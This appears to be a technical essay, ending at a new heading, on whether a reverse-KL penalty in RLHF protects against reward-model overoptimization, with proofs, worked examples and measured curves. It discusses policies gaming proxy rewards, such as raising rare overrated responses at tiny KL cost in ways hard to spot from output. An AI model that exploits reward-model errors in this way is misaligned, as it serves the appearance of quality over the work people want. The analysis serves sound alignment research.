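# Limits of the reverse-KL penalty as protection against reward overoptimization

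## What the KL penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

The reverse-KL penalty is a term in the training objective of many language models. It limits how far training can move a model from an earlier version of itself. Developers add it because the score they train on is imperfect. The question is how badly training on a faulty score can go wrong when the model can move only a limited distance from where it started.

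In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a model that already follows instructions, usually because they trained it on example answers. This model is the reference policy, π_ref, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses y given a prompt x. The reference policy generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score. They then train the language model to generate responses with high scores.

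The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a true reward r*, and that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response whose true reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one whose true reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The proxy reward r̂ is the learned scoring function that makes the recorded choices most likely under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

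The reward error of a response is its proxy reward minus its true reward. Some error is inevitable because the data are finite and people are inconsistent, but which responses have the error matters as much as its size. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which both responses in each preference pair come from the reference policy. The reward model therefore has plenty of data on common responses and almost none on rare ones. Policy training then shifts probability towards responses with a high proxy reward, whether they are good or overrated.

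Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named the resulting failure "overoptimization" in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It is the stage of training at which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. They measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does improve at the proxy, but the proxy was the wrong target. The textbook's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

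### The objective and its solution

To hold this in check, developers subtract a penalty from the proxy reward and maximize

E_π[r̂(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the trained policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. The reverse KL divergence is the average log density ratio over the trained policy's own responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It grows when the trained policy gives substantial probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy near the distribution the reward model was trained on, where one can hope its errors are small. Other regularizers have gone in and out of use, but according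 to the RLHF textbook, most implementations still used this one as of 2026.

The problem has an exact solution, and a short proof, given for instance in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the proxy reward:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the reference policy's average of exp(r̂/β), makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

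E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_β. The exponentially tilted policy π_β is therefore the unique maximizer.

The formula also shows the limits of the penalty. Since r̂ is the true reward r* plus the error, the tilt factor is exp(r*/β) times exp(error/β), so a unit of error raises a response's probability by the same factor as a unit of true reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and the tilt leaves one response's probability unchanged. If another response has a proxy reward 0.92 higher, the tilt multiplies that response's probability by about 10,000, whether the difference comes from true reward or from error.

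Instead of penalizing KL, one can set a budget for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formulates the problem as maximizing expected proxy reward subject to an average KL of at most K. The penalty coefficient β is then the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. Lowering β raises the KL of the tilted policy, so each budget that binds corresponds to one β, and the same tilted policy solves both problems. Some developers use this correspondence to adjust β during training and hold the measured KL near a target. A guarantee stated for a budget is more useful in practice because it covers every policy within the budget, including whatever imperfect policy training produces, while a result about π_β covers only the ideal optimum.

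The correspondence depends on two conditions. First, Z must be finite, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) assumes explicitly. If very high proxy rewards are not rare enough under the reference policy, the average of exp(r̂/β) diverges and no best policy exists. Second, the reference must stay fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses training in which developers periodically replace the reference with the current model. In the ideal case, k rounds at coefficient β end at the same policy as one round at β/k, so a strong penalty in every round can still amount to a weak one overall. In practice, the repeated resets gave clearly higher true reward than the lower coefficient did, so the outcome evidently depends on the path of optimization as well as the coefficient.

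### Per token and per response

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a KL figure can refer to a token or to a whole response. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the KL of a response is the expected sum of its token-level KLs. An average of 0.02 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response. Since the reward model scores whole responses, a guarantee about reward naturally uses the per-response figure. Kwa and colleagues define their penalty as an average over individual actions, which is smaller, and they first prove their result for whole trajectories so that it carries over to this average.

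The distinction also affects training. Implementations typically apply the reward model's score at the end of the response and the penalty at each token (Bista, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives that with a penalty on the whole response, the gradient for each token depends on the log ratios of that token and all later ones, while with a purely token-level penalty it depends only on that token's own log ratio. Only the whole-response penalty therefore discourages a token for leading the model to diverge from the reference model later in the response.

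Some implementations do not apply the intended penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined common ways of estimating the KL from samples. If programmers put the simplest estimate, the sampled log ratio, directly into the loss and differentiate it, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, and training should behave as though β were zero. Adding the same estimate to the reward gives the correct gradient. Checking that a run stayed near its reference therefore requires measuring the KL, because a reported β is only weak evidence.

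### A rare response made common

The KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a rare response far more likely can add little to the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of response once in a million times, such as an answer containing an odd string that the reward model overrates. If training raises its probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and scales everything else down in proportion, that kind of response contributes 0.01 × ln(10,000) ≈ 0.092 nats and the rest contributes 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ −0.010, for a total of about 0.08 nats.

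That is less than the KL divergence from choosing the better of two responses, which is 0.19 nats. This follows from the formula that Gao and colleagues use, in which drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Yet the trained model now gives that odd answer to one prompt in a hundred, and the reward model was probably never trained on such an answer. A set of 100,000 comparison pairs, the number that Gao and colleagues generated, would have only about an 18% chance of including one. They warn that small, well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

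The chi-squared divergence, χ², is much larger than the KL divergence for the same change. It is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, which here is about 10⁻⁶ × (10⁴)² = 100. It is larger because it depends on the density ratio itself, which is 10,000, rather than on the ratio's logarithm, which is 9.2. Huang and colleagues define χ² with an extra factor of ½. Without that factor, 1 + χ² is their coverage coefficient C, the average density ratio over the trained policy's responses, which is about 101 here. C measures how well data from the reference policy represents the trained policy, with 1 as the best possible value.

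The Rényi divergences connect the two. For an order α above 0 and different from 1, the definition is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_ref[(density ratio)^α].

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that D_α never decreases as α grows. It tends to the KL divergence as α tends to 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and at infinite order becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio anywhere. Raising the order gives more weight to the responses whose probability grew the most. The table applies these measures to three changes, each of which raises one kind of response and scales down the rest.

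| Reference probability | Trained probability | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order ∞ | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.08 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻² | 0.22 | 18 | 23 | 10⁸ |

The top two rows have practically the same KL, so a KL budget does not distinguish between them. Yet one is a mild shift between two familiar kinds of answer, for which the reward model has ample data, and the other is a ten-thousandfold increase in a kind of response for which it has no data. In the bottom row, the response starts out a million times rarer still, but the KL less than triples.

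The harm from this change depends on the size of the error. At a probability of 1%, an error of 5 inflates the average proxy reward by 0.05, and an error of 10,000 inflates it by 100. We therefore need to know how large the errors among very rare responses can be, which depends on the upper tail of the error's distribution under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa and colleagues define heavy-tailed formally as e^(tx) · P(X > x) tending to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0.

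The normal distribution is light-tailed. With a standard deviation of 1, a normal variable exceeds 4.8 once in a million draws and 7.0 once in 10¹². A Pareto distribution, whose tail follows a power law, is heavy-tailed. If P(X > x) = x⁻³, the corresponding values are 100 and 10,000. Moving from the middle row of the table to the bottom one therefore uses only an extra 0.14 nats, but it multiplies inflation by 100 when errors are Pareto and barely increases it when they are normal. Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem based on this contrast.

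Strictly speaking, no real reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. A language model with a limited vocabulary and response length can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

### Three guarantees and four positions

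"Protection" can mean several things here, and much of the apparent disagreement about the KL penalty comes from running them together. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward. One might want any of these:

- **Limited loss against the reference.** J(π_ref) − J(π) is small, so training has not made the model much worse than it was.
- **Limited proxy inflation.** The gain in proxy reward overstates the gain in true reward by only a small amount. Equivalently, the average reward error has not risen much.
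- **Limited regret against a better policy.** J(π′) − J(π) is small for some better policy π′ that training could have found.

A model that is not trained further has no loss and no inflation, but its regret is unchanged. In the worst case, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, proxy reward grows without limit while true reward stays no better than the reference policy's. Inflation is then unbounded, yet the loss against the reference may be zero. However, if inflation is limited and the proxy reward has not fallen, the loss is limited too. A regret bound that holds against every well-covered policy also limits the loss, because the reference policy covers itself perfectly. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use "regret" differently, to mean the largest shortfall from the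 best policy under the same reward function, across all the reward functions they consider plausible.

Researchers disagree about whether a KL budget protects true reward and what to do if it doesn't. Some hold that it does. Aouad and colleagues prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a budget of K nats can raise their average by at most σ√(2K), and the same argument with the sign reversed shows that the average can fall by no more than that. Kwa and colleagues hold that no KL budget, however small, protects true reward when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Huang and colleagues argue for regularizing with χ² divergence, alone or alongside KL, because it tracks how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference policy to the trained one. Wang and colleagues prefer to correct the reward signal, and their algorithm has no explicit KL penalty,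 because they think a penalty limits the pursuit of a wrong objective without correcting it.

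## The case that a KL budget protects true reward

The case for the budget rests on an inequality in which the reward model does not appear. The identity that produced the tilted policy holds for any function of the response, not just the proxy reward. Set β = 1, put a function f in place of r̂, and drop the last term, which is never positive. The result is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[e^f].

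To bound a fall in true reward on one prompt, choose f = λ(J(π_ref) − r*) for some λ > 0 and divide by λ:

J(π_ref) − J(π) ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ) · ln E_ref[e^(λ(J(π_ref) − r*))].

The right-hand side depends on the KL and on how true reward varies among the reference policy's responses. The bound therefore holds for every policy within the budget, whatever score that policy was trained on.

A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the logarithm above is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. A normal reward with standard deviation σ meets this with equality. The bound becomes KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, so

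J(π_ref) − J(π) ≤ σ√(2·KL).

The same argument with the sign reversed bounds the gain by the same amount. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) averages over prompts before choosing λ, so a cap on the average KL is enough if the same σ works for all prompts.

If true reward lies between 0 and R, it is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, so its expected value falls by at most R√(KL/2). Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound. By that inequality, two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most √(KL/2), and moving that much probability from the best responses to the worst lowers expected true reward by at most R√(KL/2).

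This is a guarantee of the first kind, a limit on loss relative to the reference policy, and heavy-tailed reward errors do not weaken it. Kwa and colleagues prove that such errors allow a very large proxy reward at a tiny KL, but the inequality also keeps true reward close to its starting value there. Catastrophic Goodhart at a tiny KL therefore wastes the training run without making the policy much worse than the reference.

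Limiting proxy inflation requires an assumption about the errors. If the reward error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_error, then by the inequality the average error rises by at most σ_error√(2·KL). The ideal optimum π_β gains at least β·KL in proxy reward, because otherwise the reference policy would score better on the penalized objective. Its loss of true reward is therefore at most σ_error√(2·KL) − β·KL, which is no more than σ_error²/(2β) at any KL.

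The budget gives only a weak bound on regret. A policy within K nats of the reference can gain or lose at most σ√(2K) in true reward, so two such policies differ by at most 2σ√(2K), twice the bound on the gain. The budget does not bound regret relative to a better policy outside it.

### What the bounds allow at realistic KL values

The table shows both bounds for a small budget and for several values of n in best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples per prompt, and Aouad and colleagues used up to 8,192.

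| KL (nats) | Where it arises | Largest loss, reward in [0, R] | Largest loss, sub-Gaussian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A very tight budget | 0.22R | 0.45σ |
| 0.19 | Best of 2 | 0.31R | 0.62σ |
| 2.0 | Best of 20 | R (no guarantee) | 2.0σ |
| 5.9 | Best of 1,000 | R (no guarantee) | 3.4σ |
| 8.0 | Best of 8,192 | R (no guarantee) | 4.0σ |
| 10.0 | Best of 60,000 | R (no guarantee) | 4.5σ |

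The first bound rules nothing out once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. The second still limits the fall in true reward, but it becomes very weak as the divergence grows. If true reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, a fall of 4σ would make the average answer as bad as the reference policy's worst answer in about 30,000.

A simple example shows that the losses allowed by the bounded version can occur. Suppose true reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy gives acceptable answers 90% of the time. A policy that gives unacceptable answers more often can lower that rate to 74% within a KL budget of 0.1 nats, and to about 5% within 2 nats.

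The best-of-n KL figures are upper bounds. Mroueh proves that the usual formula bounds the true KL from above under fairly general conditions. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the gap between the two is unbounded. For instance, if a prompt has only two equally likely responses, no policy can be more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference, but the formula keeps growing with n.

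Reinforcement learning usually moves further from the initial model than best-of-n does, and Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more KL for the same amount of optimization. Some training has no KL budget. *DAPO* (2025) omits the penalty for long-reasoning models because they can end up far from their starting point, and it replaces the learned reward with a check of the final answer. The worst-case bounds therefore allow severe losses at the distances that many runs cover.

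Defenders of the budget can fairly reply that the worst case is perverse. When true reward is normal, a policy loses the full σ√(2·KL) by optimizing the true reward with its sign reversed. A usable reward model correlates positively with true reward, and then a small step helps. As 1/β rises from zero, average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r* and r̂ under the reference policy, while the KL grows as σ_proxy²/(2β²). For small KL this gives

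gain in true reward ≈ ρ · σ_true · √(2·KL),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The approximation needs a proxy reward with a light upper tail, since otherwise no optimum exists at any β.

The same calculation explains why *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that the learned score rose roughly linearly with √KL during training. Anthropic's researchers took this as a sign that changes to the policy stayed small for most of training, and guessed that the line might be an upper bound. Mroueh's result supports this guess for sub-Gaussian rewards, where no algorithm can gain more than σ√(2·KL).

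The more serious weakness is the loss bound's assumption that true reward has a light lower tail, meaning that the reference policy's very bad responses must be sufficiently rare for how bad they are. For tails that are close to exponential, Mroueh's version adds a term c·KL, so the possible loss eventually grows in proportion to the KL rather than its square root. For heavier tails, the expectation in the bound is infinite for every λ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, identify this as the point where arguments based on KL fail. Kwa and colleagues give stock trading as an example in which the true reward, profit, is heavy-tailed. A model that could occasionally cause a disaster would be another example.

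Their Theorem 2 shows that, for every light-tailed reward, a bounded KL limits the change in average reward, and this change goes to zero as the KL does. The proof follows quickly from the inequality. A single λ with a finite expectation is enough for a bound, and setting λ = √KL makes both terms go to zero with the KL. Applied to true reward whose lower tail is also light, the theorem gives the most general form of the protection.

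### Independent errors

The budget looks best when true reward and reward error are independent and normal under the reference policy. Their variances then add, so σ_proxy² = σ_true² + σ_error². Tilting a normal distribution by exp(r̂/β) shifts its mean by the variance divided by β and leaves its shape alone. The policy π_β therefore gains σ_proxy²/β in proxy reward, of which σ_true²/β is real. Its KL is σ_proxy²/(2β²), and substituting for β gives

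gain in proxy reward = σ_proxy · √(2·KL),

gain in true reward = (σ_true²/σ_proxy) · √(2·KL).

Suppose the error and the true reward both have a standard deviation of 1. At 2 nats, the proxy reward rises by 2.83 and the true reward by 1.41, while a perfect reward model would have raised the true reward by 2. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead, the proxy reward rises by 6.3 and the true reward by only 0.63. Error then accounts for 90% of the proxy's gain, but the true reward still rises and never declines.

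Gao and colleagues derive the same proportion without referring to a particular policy. Among responses with a given proxy reward, the average true reward exceeds its overall mean by σ_true²/σ_proxy² times the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds its own mean. Any method that selects only on the proxy reward, including best-of-n, therefore raises the average true reward by that fraction of the gain in proxy reward.

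In Theorem 4, Kwa and colleagues extend this beyond the normal case. They state that if true reward and error are both light-tailed, true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the true reward of π_β grows without limit as β tends to 0. The formal statement omits independence, but they say elsewhere that the theorem requires it.

Even with independence, the theorem is too broad. The policy π_β exists only if E_ref[exp(r̂/β)] is finite, which fails for small β when r̂ has an exponential tail. For example, let true reward be exponential with mean 1 and let the error be an independent exponential with mean 2, which is light-tailed. An optimum then exists only for β > 2, so the limit as β tends to 0 is undefined. As β falls towards 2, the KL, the average error and the average proxy reward all go to infinity, while the average true reward, β/(β − 1),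 rises only from 1 to 2.

The published proof is circular, so it does not avoid the problem. It bounds the limit from below by an expression that includes half of the same limit, then assumes that half is infinite.

A narrower version is easy to prove if the true reward and the error are independent and have tails lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are. The factor exp(r̂/β) is then the product of exp(r*/β) and exp(error/β), so training tilts the distributions of true reward and error separately. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, and its average rises towards its upper limit as β falls. At a given KL, however, the average true reward is lower than with a perfect reward model, because part of the KL comes from raising the error.

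This result is odd support for a KL penalty. Under its assumptions, loosening the penalty always increases true reward, so the penalty has nothing to protect against. The penalty is useful only if one of those assumptions fails, and independence is the most likely to fail.

### Errors that depend on true reward

Kwa and colleagues show by example that independence can't simply be replaced with a weaker condition, such as errors that average zero at every level of true reward. In their example, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and meets the weaker condition.

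Suppose responses are selected when their proxy reward exceeds a high threshold t. The probability that a response passes because its true reward is high shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2) as t grows. The probability that a middling response passes because of a large error shrinks more slowly, roughly like exp(−t²/8). Nearly all the selected responses are therefore middling and overrated. Kwa and colleagues conclude that average true reward returns to 0, the reference policy's level.

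That last step is slightly wrong. Within the middling band, a response with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. The average true reward therefore tends to 1, the top of the band, not 0. The example still refutes the hope, because the gain stops at 1, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

The example becomes more damaging if the errors fall on responses with true reward between −2 and −1 and everything else stays the same. Proxy and true reward are still positively correlated, so optimization helps at first. Under the tilted policy, average true reward climbs to about 0.75 at roughly 1 nat, falls back to zero a little below 5 nats, and then approaches −1. Light-tailed, unbiased errors can therefore cause overoptimization and eventually a loss of true reward. The Donsker-Varadhan bound holds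 throughout, but at 5 nats it rules out only losses greater than about 3, so it could not have been used to decide where to stop.

### Measured curves

The best-known measurements come from Gao and colleagues and date from 2022, when the models were from the GPT-3 family. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. With d = √KL, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

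best-of-n: d(a − b·d), and reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data up to about 6 nats of KL, and the formula still predicted well when tested up to about 10 nats. The true-reward curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning both rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve is d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so policies could be optimized further against them before true reward fell. True reward peaked at almost the same KL for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for the smaller one.

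If gold scores have a sub-Gaussian lower tail, neither formula can hold for arbitrarily large d. The bound allows the gold score to fall at most in proportion to d, but both fitted curves eventually fall faster than that.

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in nearly all their reinforcement-learning runs, but varied its coefficient in one experiment. In that experiment, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy reached. A higher coefficient made the score settle earlier, much as stopping the run sooner would. At the same KL, penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold score, so their proxy reward was more inflated. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters. As it stands, it is evidence for limiting KL, but gives no reason to prefer a penalty over early stopping.

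Independent normal errors would have let the gold score rise forever, so the peak needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true reward are dependent, since optimizing for high scores may also bring out features that people dislike. They also leave open the possibility that the proxies in that experiment had heavy-tailed errors. Mroueh formalizes a version of Gao and colleagues' explanation. If overestimation grows with distance from the reference policy, the ceiling on true gain drops below σ√(2·KL) by an amount that also grows with distance. This lower ceiling is compatible with a falling gold score but doesn't prove that the score falls.

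*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the broad shape is better established than the exact formula.

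Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, to test how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and measured gold scores on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The peak's height rose roughly linearly with √(ln M), which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation and a linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. They did not train a policy, but the results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the sampled responses.

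Their theory caps the gain in true reward at σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They infer that the budget K should grow like ln(pM), and that a larger budget risks overoptimization. A safe budget would then depend on the data behind the reward model, so there is little reason to reuse a KL target from another project. However, the theorem doesn't establish the risk, because it only limits gains. Their proxy is the expected true reward given the data, and the average inflation of such a proxy is zero at any KL. The evidence that exceeding the budget does harm comes from experiments.

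### A bound for the penalty as implemented

All these results use the exact KL, whereas a training run estimates it from samples and may clip extreme values. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse that version, with both rewards between 0 and 1. They write ℓ for the log density ratio of a response and ℓ_τ for the same number clipped to lie between −τ and τ. For a fixed policy, n test prompts and m responses to each, the measured objective differs from the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

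(1 + 2βτ) · (√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nm))) + √C · ε + β · E_π|ℓ − ℓ_τ|.

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the test grows. It is about 0.14 with 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, δ = 0.05, β = 0.1 and τ = 5.

The last term comes from clipping, and more data does not reduce it. Clipping also weakens the penalty where it matters most, on responses that training has made much more likely. A response that has become 10,000 times more likely has a log ratio of 9.2, but with τ = 5 it counts as only 5, and it still counts as 5 if training makes it even more likely. Tang and colleagues recommend setting τ so that the share of clipped responses matches the sampling error, which means clipping less as the test grows.

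In the middle term, ε is the root-mean-square reward error on the reward model's training distribution, and C is the coverage coefficient, 1 + χ². If the prompts come from the same distribution in training and testing, C depends only on how the trained policy differs from the reference policy. The bound was derived for KL-regularized training, but it uses the χ² divergence rather than KL to relate the reward model's error on its training distribution to its error under the trained policy.

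KL can provide part of this protection when rewards are bounded. Errors here lie between −1 and 1, so the average error can rise by at most √(2·KL). When the response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL is about 0.08 nats and the KL bound on inflation is 0.41. The coverage bound is about 10ε, which is smaller only if ε is below about 0.04, so KL gives the better guarantee for a mediocre reward model. As the reward model improves, the coverage bound shrinks, but the KL bound stays at 0.41 because the only information it uses about the errors is their range.

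## The case that heavy-tailed reward errors defeat a KL budget

A KL budget limits proxy inflation only if very large reward errors are rare enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average proxy reward above the target. If true reward is light-tailed, these policies become no better than the reference policy as the budget shrinks.

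### Making extreme scores slightly more common

Their Theorem 1 concerns a single distribution of scores, such as the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses. The proof shifts the scores to have mean zero and chooses a threshold t, with p denoting the probability of a score above t. It then multiplies the probability of every score above t by the same factor, so that these scores have total probability c/t for some constant c, and scales down the other probabilities in proportion.

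This raises the mean by (c/t − p) times the gap between the average score above t and the average score below it. The average above is more than t and the average below is negative, so the mean rises by more than c − tp. If the distribution has a finite mean, tp goes to zero as t grows, and the rise is at least c in the limit.

The density ratio takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold, so the KL has two terms:

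KL = (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − p)] + (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/p].

The first term goes to zero because both probabilities in it go to 1. The second term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/p) once t exceeds c. For a heavy tail, p eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every a > 0, so ln(1/p) is less than at and the term is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL tends to zero while the mean remains at least c higher.

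Suppose the probability of a score above x is x⁻² for x ≥ 1, and take c = 10. When the threshold t is 10⁴, scores above it have a reference probability of 10⁻⁸, which the new distribution raises to 10⁻³. Those scores average 20,000, so the mean rises by about 20. The KL is 0.001 × ln(100,000) − 0.001 ≈ 0.0105 nats. At t = 10⁶, the same rise requires about 0.00015 nats. The table repeats the calculation for lighter tails.

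| Probability of a score above x | Rise in mean | KL at t = 10⁴ | KL at t = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁻² | 20 | 0.0105 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−√x) | 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| e^(−x) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard normal | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

Raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence needed for the same rise in the mean only when the scores have a heavier tail than the exponential distribution. For light-tailed scores, exponential tilting needs less divergence than the threshold method. It raises the mean by 10 with about 7.6 nats for exponential scores and 50 nats for normal scores. No distribution achieves that rise with less, so the divergence needed cannot approach zero.

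Because c is arbitrary, the rise can be much larger than 20. With the x⁻² tail, setting c = 10⁶ and t = 3.5 × 10⁹ raises the mean by two million with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues also illustrate a sequence in which the mean grows without limit while the KL goes to zero. They use a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and let the probability above t shrink like t^(−0.8) instead of 1/t.

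### From scores to a language model

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which choose tokens rather than scores. It relies on two properties of text generation: appending a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The new policy multiplies the reference probability of each complete response by one of two factors, depending on whether the response's score exceeds t. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference is the divergence between their score distributions plus the average divergence between their distributions over responses with the same score. The second term is zero because responses with equal scores get equal factors, so the KL divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their score distributions.

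Any distribution over finished texts corresponds to a rule for choosing the next token. Suppose the new policy multiplies the reference probability of each finished text by some factor, and let h(s) be the average of that factor over the reference policy's completions of a partial text s. The new policy then gives token a the probability π_ref(a|s) · h(s followed by a) / h(s). It differs noticeably from the reference only where one token makes an extreme score much more or less likely.

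By Corollary 1, if true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's level as the KL goes to zero. This follows from the same inequality that limits loss against the reference. If true reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the policy at t = 10⁴ gains 20 in proxy reward, but its average true reward can differ from the reference's by at most 0.14. At t = 10⁶ the difference is at most 0.02. None of these steps requires the error to be independent of true reward.

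The result depends on the assumption about true reward. Kwa (2024) warns in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post where the result first appeared, that nothing is certain if true reward is also heavy-tailed, and that true reward could even go to minus infinity. In reply to a question, he added that almost any combination of true reward and error is then possible at an arbitrarily small KL.

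These policies would also be hard to recognize from their output. At t = 10⁴, 999 responses in 1,000 come from practically the same distribution as before. Someone who read 100 responses would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an overrated one.

### No penalty coefficient repairs it

One might hope that a large enough β would prevent this. The earlier identity for the penalized objective gives its best possible value on a prompt as

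β · ln E_ref[exp(r̂/β)].

For any threshold t, the expectation of e^(r̂/β) is at least e^(t/β) times the probability that r̂ exceeds t. When r̂ has a heavy tail, that product by definition goes to infinity as t grows, for every β, so the best value is infinite and no optimal policy exists. An exponential tail causes this problem only when β is too small.

In the x⁻² example, a larger coefficient helps little. With β = 1,000, the policy at t = 10⁴ gains 20 in proxy reward and incurs a penalty of 10.5. At t = 10⁶, the penalty for the same gain is only 0.15. Raising c along with t increases the objective without limit.

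Real scores have a maximum, so an optimal policy exists, but this may not solve the problem. Suppose the x⁻² distribution stops at 10⁶, a score that the reference policy's responses reach with probability 10⁻¹². The tilt multiplies that probability by roughly exp(10⁶/β), so unless β exceeds about 36,000, nearly all the optimal policy's responses score at or near the maximum, and its KL can reach ln(10¹²) ≈ 28 nats. With a β that large, a one-point difference between ordinary responses changes their relative probability by less than 0.003%, so training has almost no effect on them.

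Unlike a budget, a penalty with a fixed coefficient doesn't keep the KL small when a few scores are enormous. A KL of 28 nats is far beyond the range where the loss bound offers useful protection.

### Selecting on a high score

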